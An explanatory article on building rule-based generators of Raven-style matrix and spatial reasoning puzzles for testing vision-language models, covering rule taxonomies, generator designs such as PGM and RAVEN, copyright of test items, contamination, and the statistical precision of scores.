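# Generating Spatial Reasoning Puzzles from Rules When IQ Test Items Are Copyrighted or Too Few

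## What do these puzzles look like, and what is a puzzle generator?

Visual reasoning puzzles are test questions that people answer by working something out from a picture, such as which figure completes a pattern or whether two drawings show the same object. The best-known ones come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven developed in the 1930s. AI researchers now give such puzzles to vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Because the published tests are copyrighted and contain few puzzles, many researchers write a puzzle generator, a program that makes new puzzles from explicit rules. Each puzzle it makes, with its picture, question and correct answer, is called an item.

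Raven's puzzles are wordless for practical reasons. According to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Raven was studying the causes of intellectual disability and had to test parents and children at home, at school and at work. Some could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. Wordless puzzles now appeal to AI researchers because they reduce the effect of language skill on scores. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), a set of program-generated puzzles in six domains, specifies its tasks through pictures to minimize that effect.

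### Matrix puzzles and their five rules

A matrix puzzle is a grid of figures with one figure missing. The grid is usually three by three, the gap is at the bottom right, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options below the grid. Raven's tests also include two-by-two grids with six options. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), a study of how college students solve Raven's puzzles, gives an easy example. Every cell holds a shape with lines through it. Each row contains one diamond, one triangle and one square. Each row also has one cell with dark lines, one with striped lines and one with clear lines. The lines run vertically in the top row, horizontally in the middle row and diagonally in the bottom row.

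The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing figure must be a square. Its lines must be dark, the one texture the row still lacks, and oblique like those of its neighbours. Only one option has all three features. Test designers call the wrong options distractors, and some of them are there to catch people who stopped early. Two suit someone who worked out only the shape, and another suits someone who got only as far as the dark lines.

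Shape, line texture and line direction are attributes, meaning visible properties that can vary from cell to cell. A rule is a relation that the values of an attribute obey along a row or column. Carpenter and colleagues went through the Advanced Progressive Matrices, Raven's harder version for able adults, and found that five kinds of rule cover almost all of it:

- Constant in a row: the value stays the same across a row and changes between rows, as when all the lines in the top row are vertical and all those in the middle row are horizontal.
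- Quantitative pairwise progression: the value rises or falls from each cell to the next, as with one black square, then two, then three.
- Distribution of three: three values each turn up once in the row, as with the diamond, triangle and square.
- Figure addition or subtraction: joining the figures in two columns, or taking one from the other, gives the figure in the remaining column, so that a circle and a cross make a circle with a cross in it.
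- Distribution of two: an element appears in two cells of the row and is absent from the remaining one, as when two cells have a vertical line and one has none.

These categories overlap a little. In a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, one person sees three directions that each occur once, while another sees an arrow turning 120 degrees at every step. Distribution of two is also equivalent to adding two figures and cancelling whatever they share. When two rules fit, Carpenter and colleagues chose the one that their highest-scoring students named most often. The overlap is mostly harmless in a generator, because both rules usually lead to the same missing figure, but the rule the program recorded may not be the one the solver used.

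Nothing in the picture marks which parts belong together, which is a further difficulty that the list doesn't show. If one cell has a shaded square and the next has a shaded triangle and a plain square, the solver has to decide whether to match the parts by shading or by shape before finding any rule.

### Rotation and folding

Other puzzles in this literature have no hidden rule. The standard example of mental rotation comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), which showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects differed only in how they were turned. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, also turned. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

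The mirror images matter because, with any other sort of difference, a person might notice a feature that only one object has and answer without rotating anything. Shepard and Metzler found that the time people took to recognise a matching pair rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees. The participants said this was because they had to imagine turning one object until it lined up with the other, and could only do so at a certain speed.

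Paper folding is easier to try at home. If you fold a square sheet in half, right edge over left, and punch a hole near the top left corner, the unfolded sheet will have two holes, one near each top corner. If you also fold the bottom half up before punching, it will have four. *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* (French, Ekstrom and Price, 1963) describes a version in which drawings show two or three folds and then the punch, and the test-taker chooses among five pictures of the opened sheet. According to the instructions for the *Paper Folding Test-Vz-2-BRACE*, the drawings show every fold, and the paper does not otherwise turn or shift.

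In a folding puzzle, the solver knows what to do and has to carry it out mentally. In a matrix puzzle, the solver has to find the rule, and applying it can then be as simple as adding one more square. Psychologists have long treated these as separate abilities. French and colleagues list Induction, which is finding a general concept that fits the data by trying out hypotheses, separately from Visualization, which is rotating, turning or folding an imagined object by following explicit directions. The division is still in use. In Riverside Insights' *Test Descriptions Woodcock-Johnson V Tests of Cognitive Abilities*, the publisher's guide to an intelligence test battery, matrices count towards fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and block rotation counts towards visual processing.

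AI researchers use the term more loosely, often calling both kinds "spatial reasoning". *Spatial IQ Test for AI*, by Hilton, Liao and Poggio, presents a generator that makes only matrix puzzles. *VRIQ* (Visual Reasoning IQ, 2026) puts matrix prediction, figure rotation, three-dimensional visualization, odd-one-out and sequence puzzles under one label. The two kinds do overlap, since a matrix puzzle with a turning arrow also takes some mental rotation. But models fail them in different ways, which a single average score would hide. A model that fails a matrix puzzle may never have found the rule, while a model that fails a folding puzzle was shown the folds and lost track of the paper.

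### The parts of a generator

A generator has four parts: a rule sampler, a value sampler, a drawing routine and an answer key. Hilton and colleagues' program uses the five rules from Carpenter and colleagues and is small enough to show all four parts.

The rule sampler chooses which rules the item will have and which attributes they govern. Hilton and colleagues give the user a complexity setting from 1 to 3, which is the number of rules, and the program may pick the same kind of rule twice. At level 2, for example, it might pick a progression for the number of shapes and a distribution of three for the type of shape. This abstract plan is called the template. It doesn't yet specify particular shapes, such as circles or triangles, so a great many different items can come from it.

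The value sampler fills in the plan. In this generator, a cell can hold one to four copies of a shape, polygons can have three to nine sides, and there are six colours. Suppose the sampler picks counts of one, two and three, uses circles, triangles and pentagons, and makes everything black. The program can now work out all nine cells, and the bottom row might be one pentagon, two circles and three triangles.

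Next, the drawing routine turns this table of values into an image and leaves the bottom right cell blank. The answer key records what belongs in that cell, three black triangles. Hilton and colleagues' program also makes three wrong options by slightly altering the rules or attributes, so a random guess will be right a quarter of the time.

Nobody needs to solve the puzzle to make the answer key, because the program computes the missing figure before leaving it out. But if another rule also fits the eight visible figures and leads to a different ninth, a solver can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. The program's random choices start from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same item, so another laboratory can rebuild a test exactly.

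An answer key can include structured facts that a scoring program can check directly. *GenPuzzle* (2026) tests models that produce images on 2,005 problems, partly from public puzzle collections and partly from generators. For mazes and Sudoku puzzles, it stores a picture of the solution. For board games and matchstick puzzles, it also stores facts such as the state of the board, the valid moves or the target equation.

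A generator for folding or rotation puzzles has the same four parts as a matrix generator, but its sampler picks operations instead of patterns. *MentisOculi* (2026) generates tasks, including paper folding, at five difficulty levels, from one operation to five, to test what it calls reasoning with mental imagery. Computers drew such items long before that. A computer at Bell Laboratories drew 18 views of each of Shepard and Metzler's objects, rotated in steps of 20 degrees.

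A puzzle generator is a fixed procedure for making puzzles, and it doesn't need a computer. The review *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) starts with a 1986 project in which the psychologists Hornke and Habon hired university students to follow written instructions by hand. At each step, the students chose a rule, a direction or a way of combining the parts from a short list. They produced 648 matrix puzzles.

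### What the model receives

A person taking Raven's test looks back and forth a great deal. In Carpenter and colleagues' eye-tracking study, one average student looked at cells and answer options sixty times while solving a puzzle with the same structure as the easy example above.

A vision-language model gets a message containing an image file and text such as "Which option, A to H, completes the grid?" Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends putting the image before the text. The tester withholds the template, the list of rules and the table of values from the model, then compares its reply with the key.

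Before the model processes an image, software shrinks it if it is too large. In an example from Anthropic, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 1456 by 819. The model then takes in the picture as small square patches, which become tokens, the units in which it also processes text. In OpenAI's cost calculator, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels makes a grid of 32 by 32 patches, so each patch is 32 pixels wide. If a matrix takes up 600 pixels of that width, each cell is about six patches across, which is plenty for a large black triangle. But a dot in the corner of a cell may fill only a small part of one patch, and a thin line gets even thinner if the image has to shrink. Unless the tester provides a tool for cropping or enlarging, the model has to work from those patches for the whole problem.

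### Three demands

People who build puzzle generators want many items, control over their difficulty, and meaningful scores, but getting all three at once is hard.

Yang and colleagues report that human item writers may lose up to half of their items when they try them out on people. A program can generate thousands of items overnight, most easily by reusing a few templates with new shapes and colours. But many of those items will be nearly the same problem, and a model may do well on them only because it has practised on the generator's output.

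A complexity setting from 1 to 3 controls difficulty only roughly. Across 32 of Raven's puzzles, Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of rules accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates when they left out constant-in-a-row rules, and 45% when they counted them. These percentages come from only twelve students, so the gap between them is rough. Hilton and colleagues' complexity level counts constant rules, so an item at level 2 with one constant rule is probably not much harder than an item at level 1. Adding rules also tends to add shapes, and a crowded cell is harder to see, whatever reasoning it requires. A designer can avoid this by keeping the cells sparse, but that leaves fewer attributes to vary and so fewer distinct items.

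The meaning of a score is the hardest of the three to establish. As Yang and Kunda explain, the developer of an intelligence test has to show that it measures what it is supposed to measure, usually by collecting evidence that people's scores correlate with their results on other tests or with something they do outside the test. Raven's tests have decades of such evidence, all of it about people and nearly all of it about particular printed puzzles. Someone who gives a model a newly generated puzzle has to argue that this evidence also applies to new items and to a test-taker that is not a person.

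## Why not test AI on the published IQ tests?

Testing models on the printed Raven's puzzles has three problems, although it would be the simplest way to rely on the existing evidence behind the tests. The publisher forbids copying the puzzles without permission. Many of them are already on the web, so a model may have trained on them. Each test also has too few puzzles to measure a model precisely.

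### What the publisher forbids

Pearson, an education company, owns and publishes Raven's tests. To try a model on them, a researcher has to make an image file of every puzzle and usually send the files to the company that runs the model. Pearson states in its *Legal Policies* (2021) that any such copy infringes copyright unless Pearson has agreed to it in writing, even for research. A court might not accept all of this, but people who buy the tests also agree to Pearson's terms of sale, so an unauthorised copy can break a contract too.

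Pearson also treats the questions and answers as trade secrets. It sells its restricted tests only to qualified buyers, who promise to keep the contents confidential. Secrecy matters because each restricted test has only one version, which Pearson says should stay intact for 10 to 15 years. The company also says it has spent millions of dollars on research and norms. Norms are the scores of a human reference group, used to convert a number of correct answers into an IQ or a percentile. If the puzzles became familiar, people would score higher and the norms would no longer fit.

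### What copyright protects

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, limits copyright to the expression of an idea. In a matrix puzzle, "one more shape at each step" is an idea that anyone may use, while a particular drawing of nine cells is an expression of it. Parts of the drawing, such as a black triangle, may also be free to use. *What Is Not Protected by Copyright Law?*, a guide from the industry group Copyright Alliance, lists simple geometrical shapes and mere variations of colouring as unprotected. A publisher's claim therefore has to rest on how the designer chose and arranged the shapes.

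The most useful guide to how different a new item must be is *Educational Testing Service v. John Katzman* (1986), a federal appeals court opinion by Sloviter. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which wrote the SAT, a college admission test, sued a coaching company, the Princeton Review, for giving students practice tests that resembled its secret ones. One ETS question began "If x = 3" and offered the answers 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27. The Princeton Review's version began "If x = 4" and offered 1/4, 1, 4, 16 and 64. The judges concluded that the company had copied the question. This should worry anyone who builds a puzzle generator, because generators also put new values into old templates.

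But the judges wouldn't let ETS claim the structure of a question. ETS had also complained that a grammar question about President Carter's cardigan was too close to its own question about history repeating itself, but the judges saw no substantial similarity. They doubted that ETS could stop a coaching company from covering the same points in the same sequence if the company used its own wording. They also removed the word "adapting" from the lower court's injunction because some ways of adapting a test are legal.

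The Princeton Review had argued that there are only a few ways to test a given concept. When that is true, copyright doesn't protect the expression, because protecting it would give one person a monopoly on the idea. The judges did not accept that this was true of questions about square roots or dangling participles. Most matrix rules can be tested in even more ways, although the argument might work for a pattern as simple as one, two and three black squares.

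The judges didn't accept a defence of fair use either, the exception that permits some copying for purposes such as teaching and research. Sloviter explained that the company's use was highly commercial and that copying a secret test makes it worthless to its owner. ETS said it had retired at least 289 questions. A university laboratory would have a stronger argument on the commercial point, but it would still have to show that its use didn't expose the puzzles. The ruling was preliminary, so the judges decided only that ETS was likely to win. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Katzman*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision has since displaced part of the opinion, on grounds other than fair use.

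Copyright can protect very short test items too. In *Applied Innovations Inc v. Regents of the University of Minnesota* (1989), another appeals court case, a software firm had copied 38 of the 550 statements in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality test, along with data for scoring the test. McMillian's opinion held that even sentences like "I am a good mixer" were original enough for copyright. The judges found the scoring data "a close question", but protected them because the test's developers had adjusted the numbers using their clinical experience. The firm had to pay about $389,000 in lost profits and royalties. So a laboratory that draws all its own puzzles still can't assume it may copy a publisher's norms. But the university claimed no rights over the research behind the test, and acknowledged that other researchers had used it to develop their own tests.

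Some lawyers think these courts were too generous to test makers. The law professor Thomas Field, in *Copyright Protection for Written Examinations*, argues that a test collects information and doesn't convey any, so it deserves copyright no more than a ruler does. He notes that defendants don't seem to have tried this argument. He advises test makers to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law instead. Even if he is right about copyright, a researcher who bought a Raven's booklet would still have promised Pearson to keep it secret.

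Hilton and colleagues, whose small matrix generator uses five rules, write that their questions are generated and "therefore not subject to the IQ test designer's copyright." They give no legal argument. The conclusion is probably right for their program, because it takes only a list of abstract rules from Raven's tests, but it doesn't follow just from the questions being generated. If someone copied the layout of one Raven's puzzle into a program that redrew it with hexagons instead of diamonds, the result would also be generated, but it would still be a lot like the "If x = 4" question.

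Both court cases were American and concerned written questions, so it's hard to say how far a drawing has to depart from the original. A cautious designer would start from a list of rules and never from a published puzzle. In their 1990 study, Carpenter and colleagues printed substitutes for Raven's puzzles, with the same rules but different figures, to keep the originals secret.

### Puzzles that have already leaked

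Secrecy matters because these tests are supposed to measure how well someone handles an unfamiliar problem. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (2026) says that matrix puzzles shouldn't circulate widely because they have to stay novel. According to an opinion by Chief Judge Motz, 22 employees of the coaching company Kaplan took a computerised graduate admission test in 1994 and showed that its questions reappeared often enough for people to memorise them and pass them on.

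An AI model is contaminated if its training data include test items or close copies of them. A contaminated model may remember an answer or a discussion of the puzzle, and do little of the reasoning that the score is meant to reflect. Companies seldom publish their training data, so an outside tester usually can't rule out contamination.

Many IQ test puzzles are on the web, where AI models can train on them. Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society, lets anyone take its *IQ Test* online. In *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,613 puzzles for testing models, including 74 from Mensa tests and 100 from Raven's tests, and released the data in a public repository. One of their Mensa sets has 35 puzzles and one of their Raven sets has 60, the same numbers as in Mensa Norway's test and Raven's standard test. Such a collection helps researchers compare models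 today, but it makes the puzzles less useful for testing models later trained on web data.

### How precise can a short test be?

The published tests also have few puzzles, which would be a weakness even if they were kept secret. Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, the version for the general population, has 60 puzzles in five sets of 12. The Coloured version, mainly for young children, has 36, and the Advanced version has 12 practice puzzles and a main set of 36. Two of the three sets in the Coloured version come from the Standard version, so the three tests together contain only 120 different puzzles. Mensa Norway's test has 35.

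A score on so few puzzles depends a lot on which ones the designer happened to include. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% interval. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of its score. For a model that gets half of 35 puzzles right, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/35) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points, so the same model might score anywhere from about a third to two thirds on a very large set of similar puzzles. At the same score, the interval is plus or minus 13 points with 60 puzzles and 3 points with 1,000.

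Testing the model repeatedly on the same 35 puzzles doesn't help much. Models often answer differently from one attempt to the next, and averaging over many attempts removes that noise. But if the puzzles happen to suit the model, they will suit it on every attempt.

Human testing has the same problem, but a psychologist usually wants to know roughly where a person stands among other people, while AI researchers often want to know whether one model is a few points better than another, or whether a new setting helps. *VRIQ*, the mixed collection of visual puzzles, shows how hard it is to detect such differences even with one or two hundred items. On 106 abstract odd-one-out puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.9% at medium reasoning effort (interval 42.5% to 61.2%) and 65.1% at high effort (55.6% to 73.5%), so the intervals overlap. On 210 three-dimensional puzzles, it scored higher at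 medium effort (50.0%) than at high effort (44.8%), and the intervals again overlap.

The model attempted the same puzzles in both settings, so comparing the results puzzle by puzzle could detect smaller differences than the separate intervals suggest. Still, the 210 puzzles alone are not enough to conclude that thinking harder made the model worse at three-dimensional problems.

### Why 1,000 generated items can be worth only 93

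A generator can make 1,000 items as easily as 35. With 1,000 items, the interval would be plus or minus 3 points if the items were independent, but generated items usually aren't.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 items from 20 templates, 50 from each. One template might combine a progression in number with a distribution of three shapes. A model that can work out that combination will probably get most of the 50 items right, whether they show circles or pentagons, and one that can't will probably get most of them wrong. After the first few items from a template, the tester learns little from the rest.

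The within-template correlation measures how strong this effect is. It is 0 if success on one item doesn't help to predict success on another from the same template, and 1 if the model always gets all 50 right or all 50 wrong. To find out how much the correlation costs, statisticians calculate the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per template − 1) × correlation

With 50 items per template and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. Dividing 1,000 by 10.8 gives about 93, so the test is as precise as one with 93 independent items. At 50% correct, the interval is plus or minus 10 points. The table shows the results for other designs at the same correlation.

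| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Equivalent independent items | 95% interval at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | ±10 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Making ten times as many items from the same 20 templates adds almost no information, because 20 templates at this correlation can never be worth more than 20/0.2 = 100 independent items, however many the program draws. Writing more templates is nearly always a better use of a designer's time than running more items.

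The 0.2 figure is only an example, and the real correlation will depend on the model as well as the generator. It should be high for a model that reads the figures accurately and either can or can't apply a given rule. It should be lower for a model that can apply all the rules but sometimes miscounts the shapes, because its mistakes will be scattered across all the templates. A tester can avoid guessing the correlation by scoring each template separately and calculating the interval from the spread of those 20 scores.

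The narrow interval is fair if the tester only wants to know how the model does on these 20 templates. Their selection then involves no luck, and 50 items from each will measure that very well. But most people who report a score on generated puzzles want to say something about matrix reasoning in general, and for that purpose the templates are a sample too. The same is true of the rules in published tests. Raven's puzzles share a handful of them, so plus or minus 13 points for the 60 standard puzzles is probably too narrow.

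### Other ways to get puzzles

Besides using a generator, researchers can get around copyright with open item banks, which psychologists have built for people who can't pay for commercial tests or need to share their materials. The International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR) started with 60 items, including 11 matrix puzzles and 24 three-dimensional rotation puzzles. The Matrix Reasoning Item Bank (MaRs-IB) has 80 matrix puzzles, and the Open Matrices Item Bank has 220. At 50% correct, 220 independent items would give an interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, which is narrower than any of Raven's tests can give.

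These banks also come with results from people. For example, more than 2,500 medical school applicants took puzzles from the Open Matrices Item Bank. Researchers can use these results to compare a model with humans, which is a big advantage over a new generator, whose items nobody has taken. The drawback is contamination, since a bank that any researcher can download can also end up in training data.

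A researcher should also check the licence, because a test that people use without paying may still be under copyright. According to RAPS's *Copyright Claim Threatens Medical Diagnostic Test* (2012), doctors used the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-question screening test from 1975, for years while its creators did little to enforce their copyright. In 2000 a company obtained an exclusive licence and began to charge for the test.

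Another option is to alter public exam questions. For many of its abstract puzzles, *VRIQ* took questions from aptitude and civil-service materials and changed the shapes, counts, orientation or styling while keeping the rule. Two people then solved each puzzle independently, and the team kept only those where both agreed on a single correct answer. This method gives a wider variety of rules than a small generator can. But a model that learned the original solution may still recognise the rule when the shapes change, and the *VRIQ* team accepts that it can't fully rule out contamination.

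Altered questions also carry some legal risk. A question that anyone can read online may still be under copyright, and changing the numbers didn't protect the Princeton Review. Human results for the original question are of limited use for the altered one, because changing a shape or count can make a puzzle easier or harder.

Someone mainly worried about contamination can write a test by hand and never publish it. The website Tracking AI, which reports IQ scores for chatbots, uses one that a Mensa member wrote, alongside Mensa Norway's public test. A new, unpublished puzzle can't be in a model's training data when it is first used, but after that its secrecy depends partly on what the AI company does with the images it receives. Other researchers can't check a hidden test for bad items or repeat the result, and a person writing puzzles one at a time is unlikely to produce the hundreds needed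 for a precise score.

Researchers could instead ask Pearson's licensing department for permission. A licence would give them the real puzzles, perhaps with the norms, but they would still have only a few dozen items and would probably have to keep them out of their publications.

Some older tests have easier terms. ETS, the same organisation that sued the Princeton Review, lets researchers use its Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests, a later edition of the kit with the paper-folding test. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned 20 of its tests into VisFactor, a benchmark for vision-language models, in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*. In an appendix on copyright, they explain that ETS makes the PDF available for non-commercial academic use and asks for royalties when researchers reproduce physical booklets to administer the tests. They argue that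 they owe none because they only had AI process the scanned items, and didn't print the tests or give them to people.

Permission for academic use is the stronger part of this argument. The claim about people doesn't fit the rest of the paper, since Yuan and colleagues also had 31 university students answer VisFactor questions as a human baseline. The students used a digital version, so the royalty on physical booklets may not apply, but the appendix gives a different reason. The argument wouldn't help with Raven's tests, because Pearson counts any electronic copy as a reproduction, whether a person or a model views it.

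Even a licensed test has a limited number of items, and they can still end up in training data. Yuan and colleagues worried that future models would overfit to the kit's fixed set of items, learning those items without getting better at the skill. So for 12 of the 20 tests, they also wrote a generator for new items.

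## How does a program build a matrix puzzle from rules?

A matrix generator works out the whole grid from its rules and then removes one cell. Suppose the template has three rules: shape follows a distribution of three, number follows a progression, and colour is constant within each row. Size and orientation stay the same in every cell.

The program then needs values. For shape, it picks circles, squares and triangles, in a different order in each row. For number, it picks a step of one and starts the rows at one, two and three. For colour, it picks light grey for the top row, dark grey for the middle row and black for the bottom row. These choices settle every cell:

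| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 light grey circle | 2 light grey squares | 3 light grey triangles |
| Middle | 2 dark grey squares | 3 dark grey triangles | 4 dark grey circles |
| Bottom | 3 black triangles | 4 black circles | 5 black squares (removed) |

The program records five black squares as the answer and draws the other eight cells. A solver works backwards from those cells, one attribute at a time. Each complete row has circles, squares and triangles, and the bottom row still lacks squares. The number of shapes rises by one from cell to cell along each row, so the missing cell, which follows a cell with four, has five. Everything in the bottom row is black. The columns lead to the same answer, since the number of shapes in the right-hand column also goes three, four, five.

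All matrix generators do something like this, but their designers write the templates differently, and that affects which puzzles a program can make.

### The same item in four generators

Wang and Su (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, write templates in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "some" or "every" object. Every rule has the same form. There is an attribute α such that, in each row, the objects o₁, o₂ and o₃ in the three cells satisfy

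P(τ(o₁, α), τ(o₂, α), τ(o₃, α))

where τ(o, α) is the value of α for the object o, and P is a relation between the three values. For the number rule in the example, α is number, and P holds if each value is one more than the value before it. Wang and Su allow three types of relation:

- Unary: each cell determines the next. The program uses arithmetic progressions here, such as one, two, three.
- Binary: two cells together determine the remaining one. The program combines them with AND (keep what both cells have), OR (keep what either cell has) or XOR (keep what exactly one of them has).
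- Ternary: the three values form the same set in every row, in any order, as the circles, squares and triangles do.

Mathematically, the ternary type alone would be enough, because a relation in which one or two cells determine the next is also a relation between three cells. Yang and colleagues think a generator should still distinguish the types, since people probably need different amounts of memory to work with each.

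To build the grid, the program picks a relation and an attribute for each rule and works out the values for every row. It can give these values to objects already in the cells, so that the same objects have a number, a shape and a colour. If two rules govern shape, the program has to add a second set of objects. In one of Wang and Su's items, every cell contains a horizontal element and a vertical one, and each follows its own distribution of three. The program can also add random objects or attributes to distract the solver, as long as they don't form another permitted pattern.

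Wang and Su call an item valid if it has at least one rule, exactly one option satisfies all its rules, and a solver who misses any rule still has at least two options to choose from. The program meets the last condition by changing one attribute of the right answer at a time. In the example, it might offer five black triangles, four black squares, five light grey squares and four more options of the same kind. Somebody who overlooks the number rule can't tell whether four black squares or five is right. The program makes an item in less than four milliseconds on average, and 24 volunteers found its items about as hard as Raven's own puzzles.

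Hilton, Liao and Poggio (2017) use a plain list of rules and attributes instead. Their program at MIT combines Carpenter and colleagues' five rules with six attributes: shape, size, count, colour, orientation and position. The example would be at complexity level 3, the highest, but the program would have to start each row with one or two shapes because it allows at most four per cell.

The list permits some items that nobody could solve. Hilton and colleagues allow a progression in colour, but their six colours (white, black, blue, red, green and yellow) have no natural order, so a solver can't tell what comes after blue and red unless another row shows it. They also allow a shape to rotate by any angle, but rotating a circle makes no visible difference. They describe no check for such items and report no test of the puzzles on people or models.

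*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much larger collection, made at the AI company DeepMind. Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) has 1.42 million questions, most of them for training models. A PGM template is a set of one to four triples of the form [relation, object, attribute]. For example, [progression, shape, number] means that the number of shapes follows a progression.

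There are five relations: progression, AND, OR, XOR and consistent union, which is Barrett and colleagues' name for a distribution of three. The objects are shapes and lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. Combining these freely would give 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 triples, but some make little sense, such as a progression in the type of line. Barrett and colleagues kept 29:

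| Object and attribute | Permitted relations | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | all five | 5 |
| Shape colour | all five | 5 |
| Shape type | all five | 5 |
| Shape number | progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Shape position | AND, OR, XOR | 3 |
| Line colour | all five | 5 |
| Line type | AND, OR, XOR, consistent union | 4 |

The program chooses its triples from this list and decides whether each will run along the rows or down the columns. It then picks attribute values that obey the triples. The remaining attributes either keep one value throughout or vary at random, as long as the random values don't form another rule. Finally, the program draws the cells.

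The program never combines a number rule with a position rule, because choosing which positions to fill also sets the number of shapes. The 29 triples make 406 pairs, and this ban removes six, leaving the 400 that Barrett and colleagues count.

PGM has no constant-in-a-row rule, but it could still produce the example. The shapes would come from [consistent union, shape, type] and the numbers from [progression, shape, number]. The colours would come from [progression, shape, colour] applied down the columns, from light grey to dark grey to black, so a person looking along the rows would see a constant colour in each.

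The fourth design is RAVEN, a dataset that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. It uses a grammar to divide a picture into parts, much as a sentence is divided into phrases and words. A scene has a structure, the structure has one or more components, each component has a layout, and each layout contains entities, which are the individual shapes. The layout sets the number and position of the shapes, and each entity has its own type, size and colour.

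According to Yang and colleagues, who read RAVEN's source code, the program chooses from seven fixed arrangements rather than using this grammar to invent new ones. The seven are a single shape in the centre, a two-by-two grid, a three-by-three grid, left and right, up and down, one shape inside another, and a two-by-two grid inside a shape. If the arrangement has two components, such as an outer and an inner shape, each follows its own rules. One rule governs either number or position, and separate rules govern type, size and colour, all applied along each row. Orientation follows no rule and serves as a distraction.

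RAVEN would put the example in its three-by-three grid, which has room for five squares. It would also need a fourth rule, because it gives size a rule even when size never changes. The same picture therefore has three rules in the MIT program and four in RAVEN. Carpenter and colleagues, who sometimes left out constant rules, would have counted two. So a researcher can't compare results on "three-rule items" from different generators without checking how each generator counts rules.

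### When one template gives three answers

The example has only one sensible answer, but that depends on the starting numbers. Suppose the program starts the rows at one, one and two instead of one, two and three, and changes nothing else. The numbers of shapes are now:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 | ? |

Both complete rows read 1, 2, 3, and the bottom row starts with 2, 3. The recorded answer is 4 because the program used a progression. A solver who adds the first two numbers in each row to get the third will answer 5, and a solver who expects every row to contain 1, 2 and 3 will answer 1. RAVEN uses all three rules, but only 4 is marked correct here.

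The template worked with the original starting numbers but not with the new ones, so a designer has to check items as well as templates. Wang and Su's definition of a valid item would exclude the new version, because their rules include any that both complete rows satisfy. But their argument that the program produces only valid items covers only the rules deliberately used to generate the item, which did not include addition or the distribution of three.

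The answer options can hide an ambiguity in the puzzle. If the only options with squares have four, six or seven of them, a solver who expected five or one will have to reconsider and may then find the progression. A designer who wants to keep an ambiguous item can therefore remove the rival answers from the options. This doesn't work if the test-taker has to produce the answer. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, had people assemble the missing figure from 20 elements, so they couldn't use a list of options to rule out a rival answer. Neither can a model when a researcher asks it to describe the missing cell in words.

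Barrett and colleagues have a related problem with progressions. They describe the values as strictly increasing in one place and as an arithmetic progression, which has equal steps, in another. If values only had to increase, any of five, six or nine could follow three and four, and the solver would need the answer options to choose between them.

### What makes an answer right?

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a person can in principle find a reason for any of the options in a matrix puzzle, and that the right one is usually the one with the simplest justification. For instance, somebody could defend two white stars in the original example with the rule "follow the three patterns, except that the last cell always contains two white stars", which fits all eight visible cells.

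Simplicity rules out the stars, but it needs a definition. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a test that measures the complexity of a letter series by the length and running time of the simplest program that can produce it. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. The test's designers used complexity as a measure of difficulty.

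The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo explains that complexity is fairly stable across languages only when it isn't very small, and the rules of a matrix puzzle are short. For example, "add the first two cells" may be simpler than "increase by one each time" in a language with a single command for addition, but more complex in another language.

Two rules can also be equally short. Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues wrote a program that solves number series from IQ tests by looking for the shortest formula (*Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*). For the series 4, 7, 12, 20, one formula adds 1 to the sum of the previous two numbers, which gives 33 as the next number. Another multiplies the difference between the previous two numbers by 4, which gives 32. Both formulas have length 5 in the paper's notation.

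Strannegård and colleagues break such ties with a list of preferences, the last of which is to choose the smaller number, so their program answers 32. This is reasonable for a program that has to give some answer, but it is a poor way to mark a test, because a person who answered 33 could not have known about the preference.

A fairer approach is to define the right answer as the one given by the simplest rule, from a stated set, that fits the grid, and to discard any item where equally simple rules give different answers. The ambiguous grid above should be discarded because progression, addition and distribution of three are each a single rule about number, so none is simpler than the others.

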